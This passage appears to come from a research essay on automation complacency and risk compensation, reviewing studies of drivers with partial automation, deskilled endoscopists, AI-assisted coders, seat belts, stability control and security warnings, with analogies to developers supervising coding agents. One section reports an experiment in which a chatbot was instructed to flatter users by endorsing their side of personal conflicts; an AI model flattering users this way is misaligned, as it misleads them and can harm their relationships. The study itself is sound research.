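
Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a similar idea in a simulated flight of three half-hour sessions. Participants again had a joystick task and a fuel task while automation monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been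 monitoring poorly took them over. A control group left the automation on throughout.

All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Two of the groups then did the task by hand for ten minutes, and both caught significantly more failures than before once the automation was running again. The improvement lasted through the remaining 40 minutes of the simulation, but that is too short to tell whether a developer who reviewed commands by hand on Monday would still be more attentive on Friday.

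Other researchers let people see the automation fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers measured how much of the relevant information each participant looked at before accepting a diagnosis, which comes closer to Moray and Inagaki's standard than counting missed failures. Participants who had seen the aid fail checked more, but the extra checking did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis later.

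Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. In one study she cites, people performed worse with a computer aid because they still made every decision themselves and checking the aid was extra work. A company could instead add harmless test commands to the ones a developer reviews and report how many the developer caught. This would give the developer practice without making the agent less reliable, but it would take time and might only teach people to recognise the tests.

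### Drivers with partial automation

Millions of people now supervise automation in their cars. Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has worked with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how drivers behave over weeks of use.

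An early study gave volunteers a Volvo for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, by the end of the month, people using the lane-keeping system, Pilot Assist, were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged as they had been at first. By then, they were also over 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as when they drove manually.

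In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) analysed 29 drivers in three groups, who drove a Volvo for four weeks. In two groups, drivers were more likely to do things such as eat or use a phone in their second fortnight with Pilot Assist, the car's partial automation system, than in their first. The researchers had recruited the third group from people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. This group's behaviour did not change because its drivers were distracted from the beginning. They were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024).

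All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but drivers chose when to switch it on. Some may have switched it on because they wanted to eat or answer a message, or because the road was empty, so the comparison probably overstates how much distraction the system causes. The rise in distraction over time in two of the groups is better evidence that drivers adapted, although the size of the rise is uncertain because each group had only about ten drivers.

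A separate study looked at how 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month responded to its system for keeping drivers attentive. Tesla's Autopilot used a sensor in the steering wheel to detect the driver's hands. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car displayed a reminder, then gave louder and more insistent warnings. A driver who ignored them all lost the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

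The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half the cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% as drivers learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also looked away from the road more and had both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder.

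A driver's answer to a reminder proves only that the driver noticed it, so the faster answers each week did not prove that the reminders were working better. Approved permission prompts are weak evidence of attention for the same reason.

IIHS did not measure whether the Tesla and Volvo drivers crashed more. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, some of them may have been right to relax on a clear highway. But drivers using these systems must be able to take over at short notice, and missing the moment can be fatal. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026) discusses two deadly crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. In one of them, in Texas, the driver was looking for directions on the car's screen. Two crashes cannot show whether the system makes crashes more common, since distracted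 people also crash ordinary cars.

A system's design may affect how much people disengage. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Some of their cars let the driver adjust the steering without switching the automation off, while in others any steering input stopped the lane-keeping. According to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*, drivers who could share the steering were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel. The owners reported their own behavior, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers. Still, the result fits the 1996 experiment, in which people monitored a task better after doing some of it themselves.

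### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge also predicted that operators would lose their skills. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tested this among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on live video of the bowel. Doctors there then carried out some examinations with the AI and some without it, and the researchers compared the unaided ones with examinations from before the AI was introduced.

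In the three months before they started using AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggested that regular use of the AI had made the doctors less focused or less skilled when they worked without it.

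The fall deserves concern, but we can't conclude from this study alone that the AI caused it, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations they did with AI, also a lower rate than before the AI arrived. If the AI helped at all, something else had probably changed too, such as the patients. The centres also did more examinations in the later period, 1,382 in total compared with 795, and busier doctors may look less carefully.

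Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, provide firmer evidence about people who are still learning. They randomly assigned half of 52 software developers to use an AI assistant while completing tasks with a programming library they did not know. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Assisted developers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who only had it write the code. A same-day quiz is weak evidence of skill months later, but developers who do not understand what a command does cannot judge whether it is dangerous, however carefully they read it.

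### Code assistants and confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, an experiment first reported in 2022, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three had an assistant built on an OpenAI model from that period, and 14 worked alone. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code overall, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Among them, people who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities.

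The first of these findings is now mostly of historical interest because the model was far weaker than those of 2026. Other studies found less harm even with models of the same era. In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023), 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory errors easily become security holes. Students with an AI assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. In *A user-centered security evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2024), a study with 25 participants, access to GitHub's assistant made no difference to security on the easier problem and was associated with more secure code on the harder one.

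Neither of these experiments repeated Perry and colleagues' tasks, so they do not show that the original result was wrong, but they do suggest that it depended on the task and the people. The gap between programmers' confidence and the security of their code is more relevant to background safety tools than the quality of the code, because better models will not necessarily close it. If a new assistant writes much safer code and the programmer's confidence stays the same, that confidence is better justified. But if confidence also rises, the programmer may stop checking the cases where the assistant still fails.

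### What a warning can do

One easy remedy is to tell people about an AI system's faults. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). Each of the 2,610 participants talked with a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as justified.

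One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the conversation throughout. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with users when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the conflict and how willing they were to repair it.

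The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their wish to use it again, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The labels did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they were right or increase their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

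The labels may still have had a small influence on people's judgment that the experiment was not large enough to detect, though a large influence is unlikely. With the two stronger labels, people's belief that they were right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than some of the changes in opinion. The experiment could not rule out a fall of up to 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about.

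Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning may change what people think when they evaluate the chatbot, while flattery may work by making them feel understood, a feeling the labels did not reduce. A developer who skips a check may have different reasons, such as a deadline. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes also gives the developer something specific to do, unlike a banner about a chatbot's character. Even so, if developers correctly said in a survey that an automated reviewer can fail, that would not show that they check its decisions.

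## 2000 to 2026: controlled tests of risk compensation

People choose much of their own safety equipment, which makes its effect on their behaviour hard to measure. A cautious cyclist is more likely to buy a helmet, and a driver is more likely to fasten a seat belt when the road looks dangerous. Since 2000, researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying changes in the law, using random assignment and comparing nearly identical cars. Like Peltzman, they have also looked at harms that the protection cannot affect directly, such as pedestrian deaths after more drivers start wearing belts.

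### Seat-belt laws

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every US state between 1983 and 1997, when nearly all of them introduced a belt law. They estimated how much each law raised belt use, then how deaths changed with the part of belt use due to the laws. A simple comparison would have been misleading, because more belt use went with more deaths inside cars in the raw data, probably since people buckle up where driving is dangerous. Some earlier researchers had not allowed for this and took similar results as evidence of risk compensation.

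Seat belt laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. A 10% rise in belt use cut deaths among car occupants by about 1.3%. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly.

The study could still have missed a small increase in deaths outside cars. Given its margin of error, a 10% rise in belt use might have raised those deaths by up to about 2%. With roughly 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside them, that upper limit would mean about 100 extra deaths outside cars, or about a fifth of the roughly 465 lives saved inside them.

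Belts did save fewer lives than the government expected. It forecast that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, whereas Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. Riskier driving could explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that the people who started wearing belts because of a law were already safer drivers than those who still refused, so belts had fewer deaths to prevent.

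*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop unbelted drivers cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and the main analyses again found no effect on deaths outside cars. The second result is less secure, because three of the four analyses that gave more populous states more weight linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside cars.

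### Helmets and vaccines

Gamble and Walker randomly assigned people to wear either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, supposedly as a mount for an eye tracker. The University of Bath's *Helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking* reports that 80 adults took part. They played a computer game in which each button press inflated a balloon and added to their winnings, but they lost the money from that round if the balloon burst. People in helmets pumped more than people in caps and scored higher on a questionnaire about sensation seeking.

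A helmet cannot protect anyone from a bursting balloon, so these people were not trading protection for speed like Peltzman's driver. Perhaps wearing the helmet made them feel bolder. The experiment cannot show that helmets change how people cycle, and its result has not held up well. A later German experiment, which recorded brain activity during a gambling game, did not find that people in helmets generally made riskier choices. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019), a systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, covered 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmet wearers take more risks, three had mixed results and two supported it. Most of the studies did not assign helmets at random, so if careful people are more likely to choose helmets, that could hide a small effect.

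The laboratory result is also a poor guide to software that nobody notices. Gamble and Walker's participants did not think of the helmet as protection, but they could feel it on their heads, whereas a classifier running on a company's servers gives no such cue.

Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, allowed a much larger test. Some parents feared that vaccinated girls would take more sexual risks. In Ontario, a girl's date of birth determined whether she could get the vaccine free at school, so Smith, Kaufman and colleagues (2015) could compare about 260,000 girls on either side of the cut-off. They counted pregnancies and sexually transmitted infections that the vaccine does not prevent. Vaccinated girls had 0.96 times the risk of these outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.14. An increase of more than 14% is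 unlikely, though the records would not show changes in behaviour that did not lead to a pregnancy or a diagnosis. The vaccine also removes only one of several dangers, so girls who understood this had little reason to change their behaviour.

### Roofers with a safety line

Roofers have a reason to take more risks when they are protected, because they can reach more of the roof by going near the edge. *Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces* (De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants laid shingles on a real sloping roof while a virtual scene made it seem 20 feet above the ground. They worked under three levels of protection, involving guardrails and a system to catch them if they fell. With more protection, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%.

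The 55% rise is the largest increase, and it measures exposure to a fall rather than injuries. By the break-even arithmetic, a rise of that size cancels the benefit only if the equipment prevents less than about 35% of the injuries that would otherwise follow. A working harness and guardrail should prevent many more, so the roofers probably kept most of the protection. The participants also knew they could not fall 20 feet, which may have made them bolder than they would be on a building site.

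De la Garza and colleagues think people compensate less when they choose a precaution themselves. They cite a study of pizza-delivery drivers at two stores, each with a goal of stopping completely at intersections at least 80% of the time. Drivers at one store helped to set the goal, while managers imposed it at the other. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped to set it also used their turn signals and seat belts more. De la Garza and colleagues also cite a finding that people who chose to wear face masks outdoors early in the pandemic kept further from others. The masks may not have caused this, since people who choose to wear one may already be more careful.

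### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) is probably the road-safety device most like a background safety tool. When a car begins to slide away from the path the driver is steering, ESC brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to bring it back. Drivers often don't know it has acted, according to *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), a report for the US road-safety regulator. The regulator required ESC in new cars and light trucks built from September 2011.

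Most owners of cars with electronic stability control (ESC) know they have it. Vadeby (2009), in *Car drivers perceptions of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) and Anti-lock Braking Systems*, reports a Swedish postal survey answered by 959 drivers. Of those with ESC, 90% knew they had it, but more than 35% of those without it wrongly thought they did. Awareness was lower in a Canadian telephone survey, where 63% of owners of cars with ESC knew about it. Of those who knew, 23% had noticed lasting changes in their own driving, or about one in seven of all the owners.

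Vadeby also asked drivers to imagine a badly rutted country road in pouring rain, with large puddles and a limit of 90 km/h. They said they would be more likely to drive at the limit if the car had ESC. These are stated intentions, not observed driving, and because each person answered both with and without ESC in mind, the question may have led them to think their answers should differ. Vadeby notes that drivers may also have been describing how they thought ESC was meant to be used. If the intentions are real, the most worrying drivers are those who wrongly believe they have ESC, because they would take the extra risk without the protection, like a developer who thinks an automated reviewer checks commands that it never receives.

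Most of the evidence on ESC's effects comes from crash records. Webb compared 122 car and truck models just before and just after ESC became standard. Among vehicles in police-reported crashes, the risk that the crash was a single-vehicle rollover was 47.7% lower for those with ESC (confidence interval 16% to 67%).

This estimate could miss risk compensation, because Webb compared vehicles travelling at the same speed. If ESC led people to drive faster, the estimate would leave out the added danger. In the same analysis, each extra mile per hour went with a rise of about 4.5% in rollover risk. At that rate, drivers with ESC would have to go nearly 15 mph faster to lose the whole benefit. The calculation is rough, since the police did not record a speed for about half the vehicles and speed also makes other crashes worse, but few drivers can have sped up by that much.

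A more general problem affects most research on ESC. Researchers rarely know how far each car has travelled, so they use the number of crashes that ESC should not affect, such as rear-end collisions, as a proxy. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (2024), af Wåhlberg and Dorn point out that this method can make ESC look more effective when drivers are careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars without ESC have 100 rollovers and 1,000 rear-end collisions, while the same number of cars with ESC have 50 rollovers and 1,000 rear-end collisions. The ratio of rollovers to rear-end collisions is half as large with ESC, so researchers report a 50% reduction in rollovers. If drivers with ESC become less attentive and have 1,250 rear-end collisions, the ratio falls further and researchers report a 60% reduction, even though the drivers have become more dangerous.

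Studies that count crashes per vehicle avoid this problem. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn list one by Keall and Newstead, which covers Australia and New Zealand from 2008 to 2017. Cars with ESC had 64% fewer rollovers per registered vehicle and 8.9% fewer crashes of all kinds. The overall reduction is much smaller because most crashes do not involve a loss of control, but it accounts for any extra crashes that overconfident drivers caused. The study doesn't settle the matter, since people who buy cars with ESC may be more careful to begin with.

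In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on crashes*, a 2011 review of 12 studies, Høye estimated that ESC prevents about 40% of crashes involving loss of control, but warned that this figure was probably somewhat too high. Crashes between vehicles hardly changed, and Høye judged that changes in driver behaviour were unlikely to cancel the benefit. That seems right for ESC overall, but the steady number of crashes between vehicles is weak evidence that nobody drove differently, because ESC should prevent a few of these crashes and slightly less careful driving could have caused as many new ones.

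The lowest estimate of ESC's benefit comes from national trends. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (2023), af Wåhlberg and Dorn found that US deaths between 1991 and 2021 fell more slowly than earlier research implied they should have as ESC spread. The benefit for rollovers was at most two thirds of earlier estimates, and they found no benefit for single-vehicle crashes. If changed behaviour explained the whole shortfall, Evans's feedback factor would be −0.33 or lower for rollovers and about −1 for single-vehicle crashes. However, the earlier estimates may have been too high because safer drivers bought ESC first, and national trends reflect many other things, including the economy and the number of cars per person. Unlike Webb, af Wåhlberg and Dorn did not compare cars with and without ESC.

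None of this research follows individual drivers for long enough to see whether they slowly become bolder. The studies in the 2024 review do not account for how long each driver had been using ESC, so they could miss a change that takes years.

### Brakes the driver can feel

Drivers can feel the brake pedal respond when antilock brakes activate, so by Hedlund's first condition, these brakes should change driving more than ESC does.

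*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) describes an earlier test-track experiment in which some drivers heard about the benefits of antilock brakes and practised with them. These drivers went faster, waited longer before braking and pressed the pedal harder than drivers who had ordinary brakes and no explanation. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the brakes from the effect of being told how good they were.

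Mazzae and colleagues then lent people instrumented cars to drive on real roads for two months, with antilock brakes working in one month and ordinary brakes in the other. Speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking did not differ significantly between the two. The instruments did detect the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so they were sensitive enough to pick up at least some changes in driving. But drivers rarely brake hard enough to feel the antilock system, and a month may be too short to learn to rely on it, since the Munich taxi drivers, who had far more practice, did become less careful.

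Crash records suggest another reason to doubt that antilock brakes made ordinary motorists reckless. An early analysis found that cars with the brakes had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads but 28% more fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road alone, which looks like risk compensation. But in a 2000 analysis that included newer cars, the brakes appeared to help prevent run-off-road crashes. If the brakes had led drivers to take more risks, the extra run-off-road crashes should not have faded as the brakes improved.

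The clearest changes in behaviour came among people who knew what the brakes could do and had practised using them, so feeling a safeguard work does not seem to be enough.

### Driver assistance in Texas

Newer cars combine several safeguards, including automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warnings and blind-spot protection. In *AI at the Wheel* (2026), Maheshri, Winston and Wu examined every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018. Manufacturers often added these systems to the expensive version of a model some years before the cheaper ones, so the researchers could compare versions of the same model before and after the change.

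Single-vehicle crashes fell by 14% and crashes between vehicles by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by about a third. The estimate for fatal crashes between vehicles was too uncertain to be useful, ranging from a 22% fall to a 28% rise. These figures include the effect of any extra risks that drivers took, such as texting more, so they show that drivers did not cancel out the whole benefit. Nobody knows how much of it they did cancel out, because that depends on how much the systems would have reduced crashes if people had driven as before.

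Maheshri and colleagues also checked whether people drove further with these systems, which would expose them to more risk even if each mile were as safe as before. They found no significant change in distance.

### Whether the theory survives

Several injury researchers regard risk compensation as a discredited theory. Barry Pless, a Canadian paediatrician and former editor of the journal *Injury Prevention*, published *Risk Compensation: Revisited and Rebutted* in 2016. Radun and colleagues (2018) criticised the evidence on bicycle helmets in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets: A false conclusion and uncritical citations*.

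Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had Norwegian cyclists ride downhill with and without a helmet. People who normally wore one rode more slowly without it, but people who did not normally wear one rode no faster with it. Phillips and colleagues thought the results fitted risk compensation. Radun and colleagues objected that the theory predicts that new wearers will speed up. This is a good objection to claims that helmet campaigns make cyclists reckless, because those campaigns are aimed at people who do not yet wear helmets. But the habitual wearers did slow down without their helmets. They may have learned over years to ride at a speed that felt safe with a helmet, and a one-day experiment could not show whether new wearers would also learn to ride faster.

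On the other side, af Wåhlberg and Dorn defend a more modest claim, that safety measures are known to change behaviour at times, though they admit that little is known about how long this takes or why only some measures do it. They cite the Norwegian cyclists as an example, which is the kind of citation Radun and colleagues complain about. De la Garza and colleagues treat risk compensation as the same thing as Wilde's risk homeostasis, but their roofing experiment does not support Wilde's stronger claim that people restore the original level of danger. It shows only that people moved closer to the edge.

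Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people using the word "theory" for claims of different strength. The evidence from belts, ESC and driver assistance is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people offset all of the added safety by taking more risks. The critics are right to reject that rule, and right that people have used it to argue against helmets on thin evidence. But the roofers and the test-track drivers did change their behavior, which is consistent with a theory that allows partial responses. That theory is also consistent with no response at all, so it is useful only if it can predict when people will respond.

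### How large the offset usually is

Across whole populations, risk compensation usually offsets only part of a safety measure's benefit, or too little to detect, and rarely all of it. In the seat belt studies, the likely harm to people outside cars was no more than about a fifth of the lives saved inside them. For electronic stability control and driver assistance, researchers have measured a net benefit but not the size of the offset, so a moderate offset remains possible.

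Laboratory experiments tend to find larger changes, partly because they measure risky behaviour rather than injuries or deaths. Most people who walk closer to a roof's edge do not fall. Participants in an experiment can also act more boldly without getting hurt. A 55% increase in risk-taking on a simulated roof and a barely detectable effect in national death figures may therefore both be accurate.

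People offset the most safety benefit when they know about the protection, have practised with it and get something they want by relying on it. The Munich taxi drivers and the roofers fit that description better than a teenager with a vaccine or a motorist whose ESC intervenes a few times a year. A developer who turns on an automated reviewer to avoid permission prompts is like the taxi drivers and roofers in these respects.

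The road evidence may also understate how much extra risk such a developer can take on, even if developers are no more inclined to compensate than drivers are. Traffic, speed limits and fear restrict how much faster people will drive a car with ESC, and the hours in a day limit how much more they can drive. A developer can give an agent access to ten times as many systems, or run ten agents instead of one, by changing a few settings.

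## 2000 to 2025: security warnings and protective software

Computer users regularly decide whether to heed a warning, what an app may access and how far to rely on protective software. Some safeguards, such as permission prompts, interrupt users, while others, such as antivirus programs and email filters, work mostly in the background. Both kinds are much older than coding agents, and researchers have observed how people respond to them, in one study across millions of warnings.

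### Permission screens on Android

In the early 2010s, Google did not review Android apps before people installed them. Instead, the phone listed what an app could access, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported how many people read these lists.

Researchers surveyed 308 users online, and 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People may exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop and watched them install an app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Four of the 24 people they could classify (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten knew about the permissions list but did not look at it, and ten did not know it existed. Three of those who did not look said they used to. One woman had worried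 about apps that wanted her location, but she stopped worrying because so many asked for it.

Reading the list would not have helped most people much. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed. In the coffee shop, the researchers asked 25 participants whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, no better than guessing. To know that an app cannot do something, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for it. One participant who had done some Android programming got the answer wrong because they did not know that sending text messages had its own permission.

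Everyone who installed an app saw the list, so these results cannot be explained by careless people choosing more protection. But the researchers had no comparison group without the list, so they could not tell whether the list made anyone more or less careful. Felt and colleagues saw some hope in the five participants who understood permissions fairly well and had paid attention to them. Because nearly everyone read other users' reviews before installing an app, a few knowledgeable people could protect the rest by writing about suspicious permission requests.

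### Why browser warnings did better

Web browsers warn people about sites that spread malicious software (malware) and about phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Browsers also show a certificate warning when they cannot confirm a site's identity. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded what people did after 25.4 million such warnings in Firefox and Chrome in 2013.

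| Type of warning | Overridden in Firefox | Overridden in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These figures come from everyday browsing, but only by people who had agreed to share data with the browser's maker. The rates were much higher in earlier laboratory experiments, where 55% to 80% of participants overrode similar certificate warnings in Firefox. In one of those experiments, 46% of participants said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

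Most people obeyed five of the six browser warnings, whereas only about one in six had looked at Android's permissions. Differences in design probably explain much of this gap. A browser warning filled the page, described a danger and urged the user to leave. Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right. Android's list appeared for about 90% of apps, after the user had already decided to install one. It named resources, such as "full Internet access", without an explanation of what could go wrong.

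Chrome's certificate warning had some of the same weaknesses as the Android list. People saw it often, and many of the warnings were false alarms about badly configured websites, so overriding them could be reasonable. Users overrode 82% of the warnings for the most common certificate error, which made up 56% of all certificate warnings. They overrode 57% of the warnings for expired certificates, which made up 18%. They also responded faster to the most common error. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of fatigue, though people may also have seen that error on sites they already knew to be harmless.

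Override rates can also mislead because browsers differ in whether they remember a user's decision. A user might turn back from one website after a warning but visit another nine times, overriding any warning. Firefox remembered the decision by default, so it would record one override in two warnings, or 50%. Chrome warned the user on every visit, so it would record nine in ten, or 90%. Allow-rules can similarly distort the approval rate for an agent's permission prompts, because they remove prompts that the user would have approved.

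Making a warning harder to dismiss did not seem to help. Chrome users overrode malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Overriding a certificate warning in Firefox took three steps, and about 85% of the users who reached the last step completed it. They had apparently already decided by then, so asking for a second confirmation after a permission prompt may do little except add work.

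Technically skilled users were not always careful either. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, overrode 35% of phishing warnings, while those on Windows overrode 9%. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. These users may have felt safer than they were or been curious about the blocked sites.

### Seeing the same warning again

Schaffhauser (2014), in *Research*, describes an experiment at Brigham Young University in which students said they cared about keeping their computers secure but routinely ignored security warnings. The researchers also staged a fake attack, with a countdown and the words "say goodbye to your computer". Several students rushed in to report that something bad had happened, according to WeLiveSecurity (2014). Their alarm makes indifference a poor explanation for ignoring the warnings. Anthony Vance, one of the researchers,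 blamed habituation.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain imaging and eye tracking to study habituation over a five-day working week. They found that attention to warnings declined but partly recovered between days. It declined much less when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

The same researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings that people saw while installing phone apps. People heeded fewer warnings as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller among those whose warnings changed in appearance. The experiment provides evidence about behaviour as well as attention. Changing the appearance of permission prompts could also help, but it can only get developers to look at a command, and they still have to understand it.

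### What antivirus users believed

Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, followed 50 people in Montreal for four months in 2011 and 2012. Each participant bought a laptop at a reduced price and used it as their own. Every laptop had the same antivirus program, which ran silently unless it found something. The researchers logged what people did and examined the machines every month for threats the program had missed.

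The program caught 95 threats and missed 20, a catch rate of 83%. Commercial laboratories that tested the same product in the same period reported 98% or 99%. An owner relying on the 98% figure would have expected the program to miss two or three of the 115 threats. Twelve of the missed threats were merely unwanted programs, such as browser toolbars. Excluding them raises the catch rate to 92%, but the program still missed several times as many threats as the laboratory results implied.

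Participants rated their protection between 7.5 and 7.8 out of 10 in each month of the study. People whose antivirus had missed a threat gave an average rating of 7.1, compared with 7.8 among the others, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size. Many of the people with missed threats did not know their antivirus had failed. In seven of 15 reports connected with missed threats, the user had noticed nothing strange.

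Between 60% and 72% of participants said the antivirus's messages comforted them by showing that it was working. About a third wanted more interaction with the program. Developers may feel similarly when an automated reviewer reports a blocked action. The researchers did not test whether comforted users then took more risks.

Seven of the nine participants with the most computer expertise encountered malware, compared with 16 of the other 41. The experts' odds were about five times as high, but with so few experts the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 30. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues suggested that experts might have false confidence, enjoy risk or simply use their computers more. Only false confidence would mean that experts misjudged their protection. Because everyone had the same antivirus program, the study cannot show whether having one made people less careful.

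### Do protected users take more risks?

To find out whether antivirus software makes people less careful, researchers would have to compare people who have it with similar people who do not. *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (2016) reports an attempt at this comparison, using observations of more than 200 people's computers and a survey of 249 users. Some written answers seemed to imply risk compensation. One participant felt that antivirus was necessary because they worked online and had to visit "many different websites that I do not 100% trust".

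That answer also fits the opposite order of events. The participant's job may have required risky browsing, and the antivirus may have been installed because of that risk. A comparison of people with and without the software would count this person as a protected user who takes risks, even if the software had no effect on their behavior.

Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were significantly more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. The result held after correcting for reverse causation, in which incidents lead people to get the software. But antivirus software also alerts users to attacks that other people miss, as some of the Montreal participants did. Users could therefore report more incidents even if they behaved no differently from non-users and suffered less harm.

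Some advice to companies goes further than this evidence allows. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, states that the Peltzman effect makes users behave less securely and that organisations must control it. Researchers who have studied the question are more cautious. *Theorising on risk homeostasis in the context of information security behaviour* called the subject under-explored, and Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk homeostasis in information security*, discussed how hard it is to confirm that the effect exists. Their caution seems right to me, because the antivirus studies cannot separate people who became careless from people who already needed more protection.

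### Private browsing, VPNs and the padlock

People can misjudge a safeguard because they misunderstand what it covers. Private browsing keeps a browser from storing a record of the session on the user's own device. In *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Wu, Gupta and colleagues showed 460 participants explanations of private browsing, mostly taken from popular browsers, and asked what would happen in 20 situations. Many participants wrongly believed that the mode would hide their location, block viruses or stop their internet provider from tracking them. The browsers' explanations did not correct most of these misconceptions.

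A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through the VPN provider's servers. This can hide the traffic from the local network, but the user has to trust the provider. Ramesh, Vyas and Ensafi surveyed 1,252 American VPN users in *All of Them Claim to Be the Best* (2023) and found that many misunderstood what a VPN protects and what data the provider collects.

The padlock in a browser's address bar used to show that the connection was encrypted, but not that the site was honest, since phishing sites can use encryption too. Akhawe and Felt describe several experiments on such symbols. In one, eye tracking showed that none of 16 participants looked at the padlock while browsing normally. In others, a more prominent indicator for sites with extra identity checks did not help people spot phishing. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023, after its research found that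 only 11% of participants knew precisely what it meant.

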